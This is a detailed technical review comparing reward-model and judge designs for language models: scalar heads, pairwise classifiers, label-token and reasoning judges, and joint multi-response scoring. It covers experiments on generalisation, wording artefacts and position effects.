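### A scalar head that follows criteria well

An earlier experiment shows that scoring responses separately can work far better on a similar task. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which each pair of responses has two criteria, and the response that is better on one criterion is worse on the other. One pair contains two openings for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the second is coverage of the economic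 effect on the food industry.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model on about 34,000 records and tested it on prompts absent from training. It picked the right response 98.5% of the time with the criterion and 51.1% without it. A 2-billion-parameter version reached 96.8%, about the same as Jia and colleagues' pairwise classifier and roughly 20 points above their scalar head.

Pitis and colleagues' dataset is easier to judge than Jia and colleagues'. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its criteria first and then wrote responses to fit them, and further filtering removed doubtful cases. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this made the preferences rather easy to evaluate. Their instructions also ruled out criteria such as "level of detail" or "simplicity". Whether a response discusses the economics of pizza, for example, is a yes-or-no question that a model can answer without seeing another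 response. The common adjectives in Jia and colleagues' lists include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "concise", which are matters of degree.

The starting models also differed. Pitis and colleagues began with a reward model that could already score responses, and it reached 86.7% on their test before any fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues began with a general language model and had fewer records to train it both to score responses and to follow criteria.

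Pitis and colleagues also ran a test closer to the LMArena experiment. They took 1,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name, and had GPT-4 write a criterion for each after seeing which response won. Their scalar model agreed with 90.9% of the votes, compared with 77.2% without a criterion. This test includes only criteria that favour the user's choice. On the half of their data where the criterion does the same, Jia and colleagues' scalar head reached 78.4% for the topic set and 75.4% for the criterion set.

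The comparison across studies is rough, but it makes it very unlikely that separate scoring has an inherent ceiling of around 77%. A fairer test would start the scalar head from an existing reward model and train it on Jia and colleagues' lists. Training both designs on Pitis and colleagues' data would then show whether the advantage of joint comparison depends on criteria that are matters of degree.

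### Judging quality or matching a description

GPT-4o saw both responses when it wrote each list, so a list for A tends to describe what A has and B lacks. A judge can then get the label right by working out which response the list describes. This skill is useful but narrower than applying a standard that a user stated before seeing any responses, since both responses might meet such a standard, or neither might.

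Pitis and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test suggests how much hindsight matters. When GPT-4 wrote the criterion from the prompt and responses without seeing the vote, their scalar model agreed with 78.1% of the votes, less than a percentage point more than with no criterion. When GPT-4 also saw the vote, agreement rose to 90.9%. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 sometimes guessed wrongly what the user cared about. Most of the gain still came from a criterion written to explain a known answer, and every list in Jia and colleagues' data also explains a chosen answer.

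A second result is that models predict a user's choice less accurately when they have to find the relevant preferences in a long profile. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models and reward models a user profile and asked which of two responses the user would prefer. The best models exceeded 99% accuracy when the profile contained only the relevant value and style preferences, but no model reached 75% with the full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style. The 99% is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with the short profile. The drop is still informative, since the responses were the same. Jia and colleagues' lists resemble the short profile, and their "added" version contains only two extra criteria on average.

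Judges also largely agree when they compare responses on a named quality. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) asked 21 language models to choose between responses overall and to compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After excluding two models with severe position bias, it found that two judges that had picked different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, but all of them found the same plan more specific.

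Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often weigh qualities differently even when they perceive them alike. The original lists in Jia and colleagues' data require no such weighing, because all the criteria favour the same response. Only the version with replaced criteria contains a real conflict, and a simple count decides the label there. Some attributes are harder to perceive. When Cao and colleagues' judges disagreed on the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Jia and colleagues excluded prompts that need technical accuracy, so their test probably contains few such cases.

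This doubt affects how to interpret the 95% accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the classifier beats the scalar head, because Pitis and colleagues' scalar model also matches descriptions to responses very well. To settle it, researchers could ask users to state their criteria first, then generate the responses and have the same users choose between them. A cheaper version would apply one person's criteria to pairs from unrelated conversations and have people label the pairs, with "neither" as an allowed answer.

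### Could the wording give away the answer?

Another possible flaw would affect the gap itself. In this dataset, the right answer is A exactly when GPT-4o wrote the list for A. If GPT-4o tended to phrase the two kinds of list differently, a pairwise classifier could learn to recognise an A list and answer "A" without using either response. For instance, one kind might usually be longer or contain more contrasting phrases.

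The scalar head could not use this clue, because it reads the same list in both runs and nothing in its input marks a response as A or B. The zero-shot judges could not use it either, since they never trained on the lists. A clue in the wording would therefore produce the pattern that Jia and colleagues found, with the trained classifier far ahead of both.

To explain the whole gap between the scalar head's 77% accuracy and the classifier's 97%, the wording would have to reveal the side to the classifier in about 88% of records, assuming the classifier was as accurate as the scalar head on the rest. A weaker clue could still explain part of the gap.

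Jia and colleagues looked for a difference between lists, but their check would not detect this one. They converted the criteria into numerical vectors, sorted them automatically into two clusters, and compared the clusters with the division into criteria for winning and for losing responses. The match was 0.001, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The response in position A won about half of the decided votes, so the winners' criteria and the losers' criteria are each a roughly even mixture of A lists and B lists. The two groups would therefore look alike even if the wording revealed the side every time.

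Their classifier without criteria doesn't test for it either, because it wasn't given the lists. Its modest accuracy suggests that the responses alone contain no strong shortcut for predicting the votes.

If a few telltale words revealed the side, the small 0.6-billion-parameter classifier should have learned them easily, yet it was close to guessing on new criteria. This is only suggestive evidence against such a giveaway, because the classifier might have failed to learn much of anything under these training settings.

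The missing test has a well-known precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on word and word-pair counts from the hypothesis alone. The classifier labelled a significant share of the test sets correctly because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had recognisable habits.

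The equivalent here is a classifier that reads only the list of criteria and predicts A or B. A score near 50% would remove the doubt, while a score of 80% would mean that much of the joint classifier's advantage is an artefact of the data.

Swapping the two responses at test time would be just as informative. If the list stays the same, the right answer changes from A to B. A classifier that uses the responses should change its output, while one that relies on the wording would still output "A" and be wrong. Jia and colleagues skipped this test to save computation, because their test labels were roughly balanced between A and B. Balanced labels expose a model that always outputs "A", but not one that takes its answer from the list. Swapping a random half of the pairs during training would remove the clue altogether.

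Rewriting the lists in different words would test whether the verdicts depend on phrasing. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a similar test of whether a reward model ranks the same responses consistently when the prompt expresses the same preference in other words. A model can pick the best response under one version of the prompt and still reorder the responses under a paraphrase, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether its rankings are consistent.

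### The leaderboard

The finished leaderboard provides some indirect evidence on the wording question. Jia and colleagues chose 522 user prompts, six from each topic, and collected responses from 12 chatbots. The 4B classifier compared each response with one from a fixed baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the chatbots were ranked by their share of wins. Users can restrict the prompts to chosen topics and type in their own criteria.

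The trial run used four criteria, one at a time: in-depth analysis, concise and readable answers, a creative and inspiring tone, and a step-by-step structure. DeepSeek-R1 came first for depth, with an 80.3% win rate, and last for concision, with 25.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse, with 33.7% for depth and 70.7% for concision. The depth and concision rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse.

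These criteria were not written for particular responses, and the same text applied to all 12 chatbots. A classifier that used only the wording of the criteria could not have told the chatbots apart. The wide spread in win rates therefore shows that the classifier used the responses, at least when the wording gives no clue about which response should win. It is still unknown how much it relied on wording in the accuracy tests.

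Its verdicts under the two opposing criteria are also largely consistent with each other. If the judge treated depth and concision as exact opposites, each chatbot's two win rates would add up to 100%. The actual sums range from about 96% to 108%.

This doesn't show that the rankings are right, because Jia and colleagues had no human rankings under each criterion to compare them with. A program that counted words could produce much the same reversal between depth and concision. Tone and structure would be better criteria to test, because length is a poor substitute for either. People could judge a few hundred of the pairs under those two criteria, and the scalar head could rank the same chatbots. If the two designs produced the same ranking, the 20-point gap would matter little for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of verdicts.

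### Replications and newer judges

No independent replication of this comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest recent evidence on zero-shot judges comes from Cao and colleagues, whose 50,013 response pairs come from 17 public sources, including LMArena votes. Without a stated criterion, their 21 judges agreed with the reference labels 66.5% of the time on average. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size as Jia and colleagues' main model, scored 63.8%, and a 27-billion-parameter version scored 70.8%.

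These sources include some benchmarks with checkable answers, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for LMArena votes alone. The figures fall in the same range as the 60 to 69% that Jia and colleagues found in 2025 for released reward models given no criteria. Predicting a preference without stated criteria apparently remains difficult, even for newer and larger judges.

It is unclear whether current models have closed the gap when the standard is stated. GPT-4.1 was the strongest zero-shot judge in the experiment, and much more capable models have since replaced it. It was within 6 points of the trained classifier on the original lists, so a current model might well match the classifier there without task-specific training. The lists with replaced criteria would be the harder test, unless the instructions also told the judge to count every criterion equally.

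## Tests on datasets the judge was not trained on

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the training and test records came from the same website, and GPT-4o wrote all the criteria. Mahan and colleagues in October 2024, and Wang and colleagues in 2025 for *GRAM*, ran a harder test by training several designs on one dataset and comparing them on another. Joint-comparison models beat scalar heads on the new data, by about 6 percentage points in the clearest case. However, the training data, the way a model expresses its verdict and the use of written reasoning made differences at least as large, so it is hard to say how much of the 6 points comes from reading the responses together.

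### Two training sets with different outcomes

Mahan and colleagues started every judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three of their designs give a verdict without reasoning: a scalar head, a pairwise classifier called PairRM, and a generative reward model that answers with a single label token. A fourth, also a generative reward model, writes out its reasoning first. They trained each design once on UltraFeedback and once on UltraInteract, a set of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic.

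| Judge | Trained on UltraFeedback: held-out records | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: held-out records | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 70.8 |
| Label token only | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Written reasoning, then label | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
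| Same Llama model, untrained, with written reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |

The three designs without reasoning performed equally well on held-out UltraFeedback records, so the scalar head had learned its task as well as the others. It is uncertain whether the scalar head in Jia and colleagues' experiment had learned its task as well. On RewardBench, the label-token model beat both the scalar head and PairRM. Joint comparison can't explain its lead over PairRM, which also reads the two responses together. A more likely reason is that the label-token model answers a written instruction with words already in the language model's vocabulary, whereas PairRM and the scalar head each need a new output layer.

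Models trained on UltraInteract generalised much worse. The three designs without reasoning reached about 94% on held-out records. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, which also consists of mathematics and code, the scalar head did worse than guessing, and the best of the three, the label-token model, reached only 70.8%. The untrained Llama model scored 76.6% when it reasoned in writing. It also did best on the rest of RewardBench, with 78.0%. Reading the responses together may have limited the damage from narrow training data, but did not prevent it.

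A judge scores below 50% only if it systematically prefers the wrong answers. The scalar head probably learned a cue from UltraInteract that favoured wrong answers on RewardBench, and that cue may have been formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the correct responses in RewardBench's mathematics pairs put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A judge that favoured one of these formats would gain or lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Formatting is only a guess at what misled the scalar head, but this difference in format is a good reason not to read RewardBench scores as pure measures of judgement.

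### GRAM's comparison of scalar and label-token judges

Wang and colleagues trained their judges on 400,000 records from Unified-Feedback, a public preference dataset. They tested the judges on 1,000 held-out records from the same dataset, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, a test of whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless responses. They repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

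| Judge | 8B: held-out | 8B: RewardBench | 8B: HHH | 3B: held-out | 3B: RewardBench | 3B: HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Scalar head with added text-prediction loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Label token | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Label token with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
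| Full GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The plain scalar head beat the plain label-token judge on familiar data and lost to it on new data, at both model sizes. The lead on familiar data is only 2 or 3 points on a test of 1,000 pairs, so it could partly be chance. The 6-point deficit on RewardBench is much more reliable. In the 8-billion-parameter models it appears in all four sections, from 4.7 points on Safety to 7.9 on Chat, so the formatting of the mathematics answers can't explain it.

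Full GRAM adds an earlier training stage that needs no preference labels. The model reads a prompt and learns to write two different responses to it, one after the other, by minimising

first-stage loss = −log P(response A, response B | prompt)

After this first stage, GRAM learns to label pairs in the usual way, with label smoothing. Smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, so most of the further rise to 85.1 probably comes from the first stage. The main comparison does not include a scalar head trained with the same first stage, so GRAM's 11-point lead over the scalar head combines the effects of a different input, a different output and extra training.

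Wang and colleagues also list a released pairwise model from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) with a RewardBench score of 90.4, higher than any judge in the table above. It was trained on different data, so we can't tell from its score how much the pairwise design matters. The row may also be mislabelled. Its scores of 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard are identical to those in the original RewardBench paper for ArmoRM, a model that scores each response separately. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM as a baseline, but their main table has no row for it.

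### Do scalar heads overfit?

Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar heads do worse on new data because they overfit. In their view, the ranking loss gives a strong training signal, and a capable language model fits it too easily when it only has to turn one response into one number. A label-token judge has a harder task because its input contains two responses and an instruction, and this variety helps it learn something more general.

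The part about the loss is unconvincing, because a label-token judge minimises the same ranking loss on the scores of its two labels, as Wang and colleagues' derivation shows. The scalar head also does not seem to have memorised its training records, since it did better than the label-token judge on held-out records from the same dataset. It may have learned patterns specific to Unified-Feedback, such as the style of the chatbots that usually win there. These patterns would help on new records from the same source but make the judge less accurate on other datasets.

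The scalar head with an added text-prediction loss is a useful check because it receives the same input as the plain scalar head. The added loss trains the model to keep predicting text while it learns to score responses. With 8 billion parameters, this raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.3 points, more than half of the gap to the label-token judge, and closed most of the gap on HHH-Alignment. Better training can therefore close much of the gap at this size without joint comparison. Accuracy on the held-out records also rose by 3.4 points, which suggests that the plain scalar head was a weak baseline. But with 3 billion parameters, the same loss made the scalar head worse on all three tests.

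Freezing some of the language model's weights during training also had mixed effects, raising the larger label-token judge's RewardBench score from 80.0 to 82.6 but lowering the smaller one's from 78.8 to 76.8. If overfitting were the whole explanation, these limits on training should have helped more consistently.

The two designs also differ in ways that have little to do with overfitting:

- The label-token judge reads an instruction to compare the responses on quality, relevance and clarity.
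- It starts with some ability to judge. Mahan and colleagues' untrained Llama model picked the right label on RewardBench 60.6% of the time without reasoning, whereas a new scalar head starts by guessing.
- Wang and colleagues average its verdicts over both orders of the responses, which should cancel some of its errors.

An experiment that changed only the input would compare the label-token judge with a model that reads one response, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. If both models did equally well on new data, joint comparison would not be the cause of the gap.

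### Best-of-N sampling and judging summaries

Wang and colleagues also used their judges for best-of-N sampling. A Llama model wrote up to 244 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval2, a set of general instructions, and each judge picked one. Two other reward models, called the proxy and the oracle, then rated the chosen responses. The proxy was trained on 40,000 Unified-Feedback records, so its ratings measured how well a judge had learned the preferences in its own training data. The oracle was trained on AlpacaFarm, whose preference data matches the test prompts more closely.

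The scalar head's picks scored well with the proxy and less well with the oracle, in line with the pairwise results. The number of candidates mattered too. Wang and colleagues measured how far selection moves the responses away from the chatbot's ordinary output with the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This value is 0 for one response and about 4.5 for 244. The oracle scores of the baseline judges began to fall once the value passed 3, or about 54 responses. More candidates make it more likely that at least one is a bad response the judge overrates. GRAM largely avoided this decline. The oracle is itself a reward model, so these results show agreement with another judge, not with people.

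In another test, Wang and colleagues adapted GRAM to judge summaries. With 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs in the dataset.

Another experiment measured how much of this came from the first training stage. It used 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries to compare models that differed in the unlabelled responses they were trained on in that stage.

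| First stage, before training on 5,000 labelled pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general response pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general response pairs, including summaries | 71.6 |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Training on unlabelled responses from other tasks raised the score on summaries by 11 points. This training is not specific to joint comparison, so a developer could also attach a scalar head to the language model after the first stage. Comparing that model with GRAM would show which part of the method matters on new tasks.

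### The same input with a different way of computing the score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that both read one response at a time. One is a scalar head. The other has no extra layer and uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. It scores a response by how much more likely the model is to write it after training than before:

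implicit reward = β · ln( P_after(response | prompt) / P_before(response | prompt) )

Here β is a fixed positive constant. Both designs train on the same records with the same ranking loss. Razin and colleagues ran the comparison three times on each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
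| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback records | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same records, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH records | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The scalar head handled reworded responses better, but the implicit reward was 10 points better when judges trained on general chat assessed mathematics and code. Neither design can compare the candidates before scoring them, so a gap larger than the one in *GRAM* can appear even between judges that take the same input. Which design does better can also depend on the kind of shift, so a single figure for "generalisation" is misleading.

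Razin and colleagues explain the scalar head's robustness to rewording by working out what one training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. They assume that only the output layer changes and that the language model's internal vectors stay fixed. For a scalar head,

change in score = η · g · h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Each h is the vector the language model produces for a prompt and response, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability the judge assigned to the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response has the vector (1, 0) and the rejected one (0, 1). A paraphrase of the chosen response might have the vector (0.9, 0.1). Its dot product with the difference between the two original vectors, (1, −1), is 0.8, so its score rises too, even if it shares no words with the chosen response. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar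 meanings, so a preference the scalar head learns from one wording can also apply to another.

The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response. Training makes the tokens of the chosen response more likely, and since next-token probabilities add up to one, this can make a synonym in the same position less likely. A paraphrase that uses the synonym may then get a lower score even though it means the same thing. In the simplest case, where every response is one token long and the internal vectors are fixed, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward gives chance accuracy on any pair of tokens that were not responses in the training data.

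They demonstrated the effect with prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement. The judges learned to prefer replies such as "A truthful reply is yes" to replies such as "My judgement: no". On the original wording, the scalar head and the implicit reward were both always right. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the scalar head was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

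This mechanism doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave this open. They did rule out the idea that its weaknesses come from having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both designs to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly above the scalar head's 98.0%, even though its language model couldn't produce a single correct route.

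Razin and colleagues also tested the "Yes" or "No" design, in which the model reads one response and its probability of "Yes" is the score. Like the scalar head, this design was more robust to rewording than the implicit reward. They did not compare it with a judge that reads both responses, so neither paper has the comparison that would isolate the effect of joint reading in *GRAM*.

Their RewardMATH results also help interpret the failures after training on UltraInteract. A scalar head trained on RewardMATH reached 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, whereas Mahan and colleagues' scalar head, trained on mathematics, code and logic, fell below chance on the section that contains those pairs. That section also includes code, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, training on the same subject as the test evidently doesn't guarantee good results, and the form of the problems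 and answers may matter as much as the subject.

### What written reasoning adds

In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning helped most after narrow training. Judges trained on UltraInteract scored 87.2% on RewardBench's Reasoning section with written reasoning and 70.8% with only a label. After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning model beat the label-token model by 3 points on RewardBench overall. This lead came largely from the Safety section, where the reasoning model scored 91.0% and PairRM, the best model without reasoning, scored 81.8%.

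The smaller lead after UltraFeedback training may be due to majority voting over 32 verdicts. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench for the judges that reason, about as much as the whole lead. A label-only model gains little from voting because its samples all come from the same pair of label probabilities, while a reasoning model can generate different reasoning each time. After UltraInteract training, voting added 4.9 points, far too little to explain the 16-point gap.

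How the model learned to reason also made a large difference. In the successful version, the model judged training records, and Mahan and colleagues then trained it to prefer its own reasoning that had led to right verdicts over reasoning that had led to wrong ones. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes one text more likely relative to another. When the model only imitated its successful reasoning, it reached 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than before training.

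A third version was trained on explanations written by a model that had been given the right verdict. It matched the successful version on held-out records from both training sets, but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations were too unlike the model's own reasoning, so it could reproduce them on familiar material but judged poorly on other material. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was 20 times as high as for the other versions and may have changed the model too much.

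Training on reasoning from stronger models caused similar problems. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. When only the first of three rounds used GPT-4's reasoning and the model then practised on its own, it reached 71.7% and 78.3%. When the model started from the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead, its accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed near 70% over the three rounds, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4%. Testing only on held-out records from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, would not have revealed this drop.

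*HelpSteer3-Preference* makes the comparison with larger models and better labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected more than 40,000 human preference records on general requests, science, code and tasks in 13 languages other than English. They used them to train scalar heads on Llama-3.3-70B and generative reward models that write a critique before giving a score. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench creates incorrect responses by inserting errors into correct ones, sometimes changing a single word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. These are the results for models trained on all the records.

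| Test | Scalar head, 70B | Generative, 49B | Generative, 49B, average of 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |

When the generative model gave each response a single score, its entire gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where it can check the working before scoring. It was no better on chat, which is closest to the everyday preferences that most judges have to predict.

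The two designs also started from different language models. The generative one used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which had already been trained in step-by-step reasoning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues first tried to build it on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scalar heads, but this failed, and they concluded that the method needs a model that can already reason. Some of the gain on mathematics and code may therefore come from the Nemotron model's earlier training.

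The gain also depended on the training records. When both designs trained only on the English records, the scalar head scored 73.7% on JudgeBench and the generative model 73.4%. Averaging 32 scores raised the generative model to 77.1%. One generative verdict takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, and averaging 32 of them multiplies that computation by 32. Wang, Zeng and colleagues therefore consider generative judges much less practical for RLHF, which needs many scores, and recommend them for small evaluations.

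## What reading all candidates in one pass contributes

Most of the experiments so far changed both what the judge reads and how it gives its verdict. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang and colleagues come closer to changing only the input. Both of their judges score each response with a small output layer, and on pairs both train with the same ranking loss. Reading the responses together rather than one at a time raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points with one language model and by 2 points with another.

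### From search engines to PairRM

Search engines used joint comparison before chatbots did. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking* (Pradeep, Nogueira and Lin, 2021) describes a system that starts with 1,000 passages from a keyword search. A model called monoT5 reads the query with one passage at a time and scores the passage's relevance by the probability it assigns to the answer "true". Then duoT5, which follows an earlier model called duoBERT, reads the query with two of the top 50 passages and estimates the probability that the first is more relevant. Comparing every pair of the 50 in both orders takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 runs.

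Pradeep and colleagues scored each ranking by the position of its first relevant passage, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. Adding the pairwise duoT5 stage raised the average score slightly, from 0.381 to 0.392 with small models and from 0.409 to 0.420 with 3-billion-parameter models. A 3-billion-parameter monoT5 alone scored 0.398, so using a larger model helped more than adding a pairwise stage to a small one.

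*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) applied the idea to chatbot answers with the ranker now known as PairRM. PairRM takes the prompt and two answers as one input, with a marker token before each answer. A small network then turns the vectors at the markers into a score for each answer. In the underlying model, DeBERTa, each token can use the text both before and after it, so the tokens of each answer can draw on the other answer.

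In a test of PairRM, which compares answers two at a time, 11 chatbots answered 5,000 instructions and ChatGPT ranked the answers. PairRM's picks had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Two trained rankers that score each answer separately averaged 3.50 and 3.66, and always using the best single chatbot gave 3.90. The rankers also differed in other ways, so the result only suggests that seeing two answers together helps. PairRM needs 110 runs to compare every pair of 11 answers in both orders, though a shorter method compares the best answer so far with the next one and needs only ten comparisons.

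### One run for all the candidates

*You Only Judge Once* uses multi-response scoring, which avoids this growth in the number of pairs by putting all the responses in one input. Its judges use vision-language models, which read images or video along with text. A two-layer network turns the model's vector at the last token of each response into that response's score.

Yang and colleagues compared this design with separate scoring on the same 73,000 preference records, using two language models with 4 billion parameters each.

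| Test | Molmo2-4B, together | Molmo2-4B, separately | Qwen3-VL-4B, together | Qwen3-VL-4B, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (image pairs) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (image pairs) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (image pairs) | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| VideoRewardBench (video pairs) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
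| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring beat separate scoring on all six tests. However, the same model averaged 59.7% as a zero-shot judge, so training it to score responses separately made it worse. As in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the separate judge may have been badly trained. The largest gap, 24 points, is on MM-RLHF RewardBench, and the project behind that benchmark also supplied some of the full model's training data. The average gap on the other five tests is 8 points.

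With Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring beat joint scoring by 2 to 4 points on all three image-pair tests. Joint scoring was ahead by 7 to 9 points on both best-of-four tests and the video pairs. The difference in training loss may have contributed to the best-of-four results, but it doesn't explain the video result. When a training record has more than two responses, the joint judge learns to pick the best of the whole set, while the ranking loss used for separate scoring compares only two.

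The Qwen comparison may also have used unequal amounts of training data. On five of the six tests, the joint judge's scores are identical to those of the Qwen judge in the paper's main results, where the Molmo judge was trained on the full set of 436,000 records. The main results may have used the smaller set for Qwen. But if the joint judge in the comparison had six times as much data, its 2-point lead would be weak evidence that joint reading helps, since training on the full set raised the joint Molmo judge's average from 64.8 to 71.2.

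Yang and colleagues also varied the joint Molmo judge's read-out and loss, one at a time:

- Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a response, instead of taking the last one, gave 64.6.
- Replacing the two-layer network with a single linear layer gave 64.0.
- Replacing the loss with Plackett-Luce, which trains on the full ranking as a series of choices (the best of all, then the best of the rest), gave 63.8.

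The worst result, 60.5, came from changing the activation function in the two-layer network to tanh. All of these changes matter less than the 11-point gap between joint and separate scoring, but nobody tested them on the separate judge, where improvement was more needed.

### How the order limits what each score can use

The joint judge doesn't compare every response with all the others before scoring it. Molmo and Qwen have a causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, give a formula for the resulting scores in a recommendation system with the same layout:

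score of candidate i = f(shared context, candidate i, the candidates before it, its position)

The first response therefore gets its score as if it were alone, and only the last response's score can depend on all the others.

With two candidates, only the second score can reflect how they compare. Suppose A comes first and scores 1.2. To give A a 0.69 chance of being preferred, the judge must score B at 0.4, a gap of 0.8. If B comes first instead and scores 0.9, the judge must score A at 1.7 to give A the same chance. A's score changes from 1.2 to 1.7 with the order, which is harmless because only the gap determines the preference probability.

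The mask doesn't restrict which preferences between two responses the judge can represent, because the judge can set the second score freely after reading both. But the design doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. If A scored only 0.7 in second place, B would win with a probability of about 0.55, and the verdict would depend on the order.

With three or more candidates, later responses cannot change the gap between the scores of two earlier ones. Suppose A and B give different answers to a mathematics problem, and A scores higher because its working looks more careful. Response C then includes a check that exposes A's mistake but never reaches an answer. The judge can score C low, but it can't revise the earlier scores to put B above A. If C had come first, the judge could have used the check when scoring both A and B. Reading out all the scores after the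 last response, for example at one extra token per response, would remove this restriction.

Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to discourage position bias. They don't report how reordering the responses at test time affects the results, or how accuracy varies with the position of the best response. For pairs, this check would need only one more run per record.

### Switching off attention between candidates

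The cleanest way to test what joint reading contributes is to stop each candidate's tokens from attending to the other candidates and keep everything else the same. Bito and colleagues did this for recommendations, where a language model ranks 25 films or books using a user's past ratings. In the restricted version, a candidate's tokens can attend only to the instructions, the user's history and the candidate itself. The loss and the scoring method stay the same.

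The restriction lowered ranking quality from 0.768 to 0.730 on film recommendations with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These scores are nDCG over the first five places, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for ranking good items near the top. Bito and colleagues' full method also gives every candidate the same position numbers, which made the rankings almost independent of the input order. The full method lowered nDCG over the first ten places by 0.02 to 0.05 across two language models and two datasets. Joint reading therefore brought a modest gain in this task, but it made the rankings depend more on the input order.

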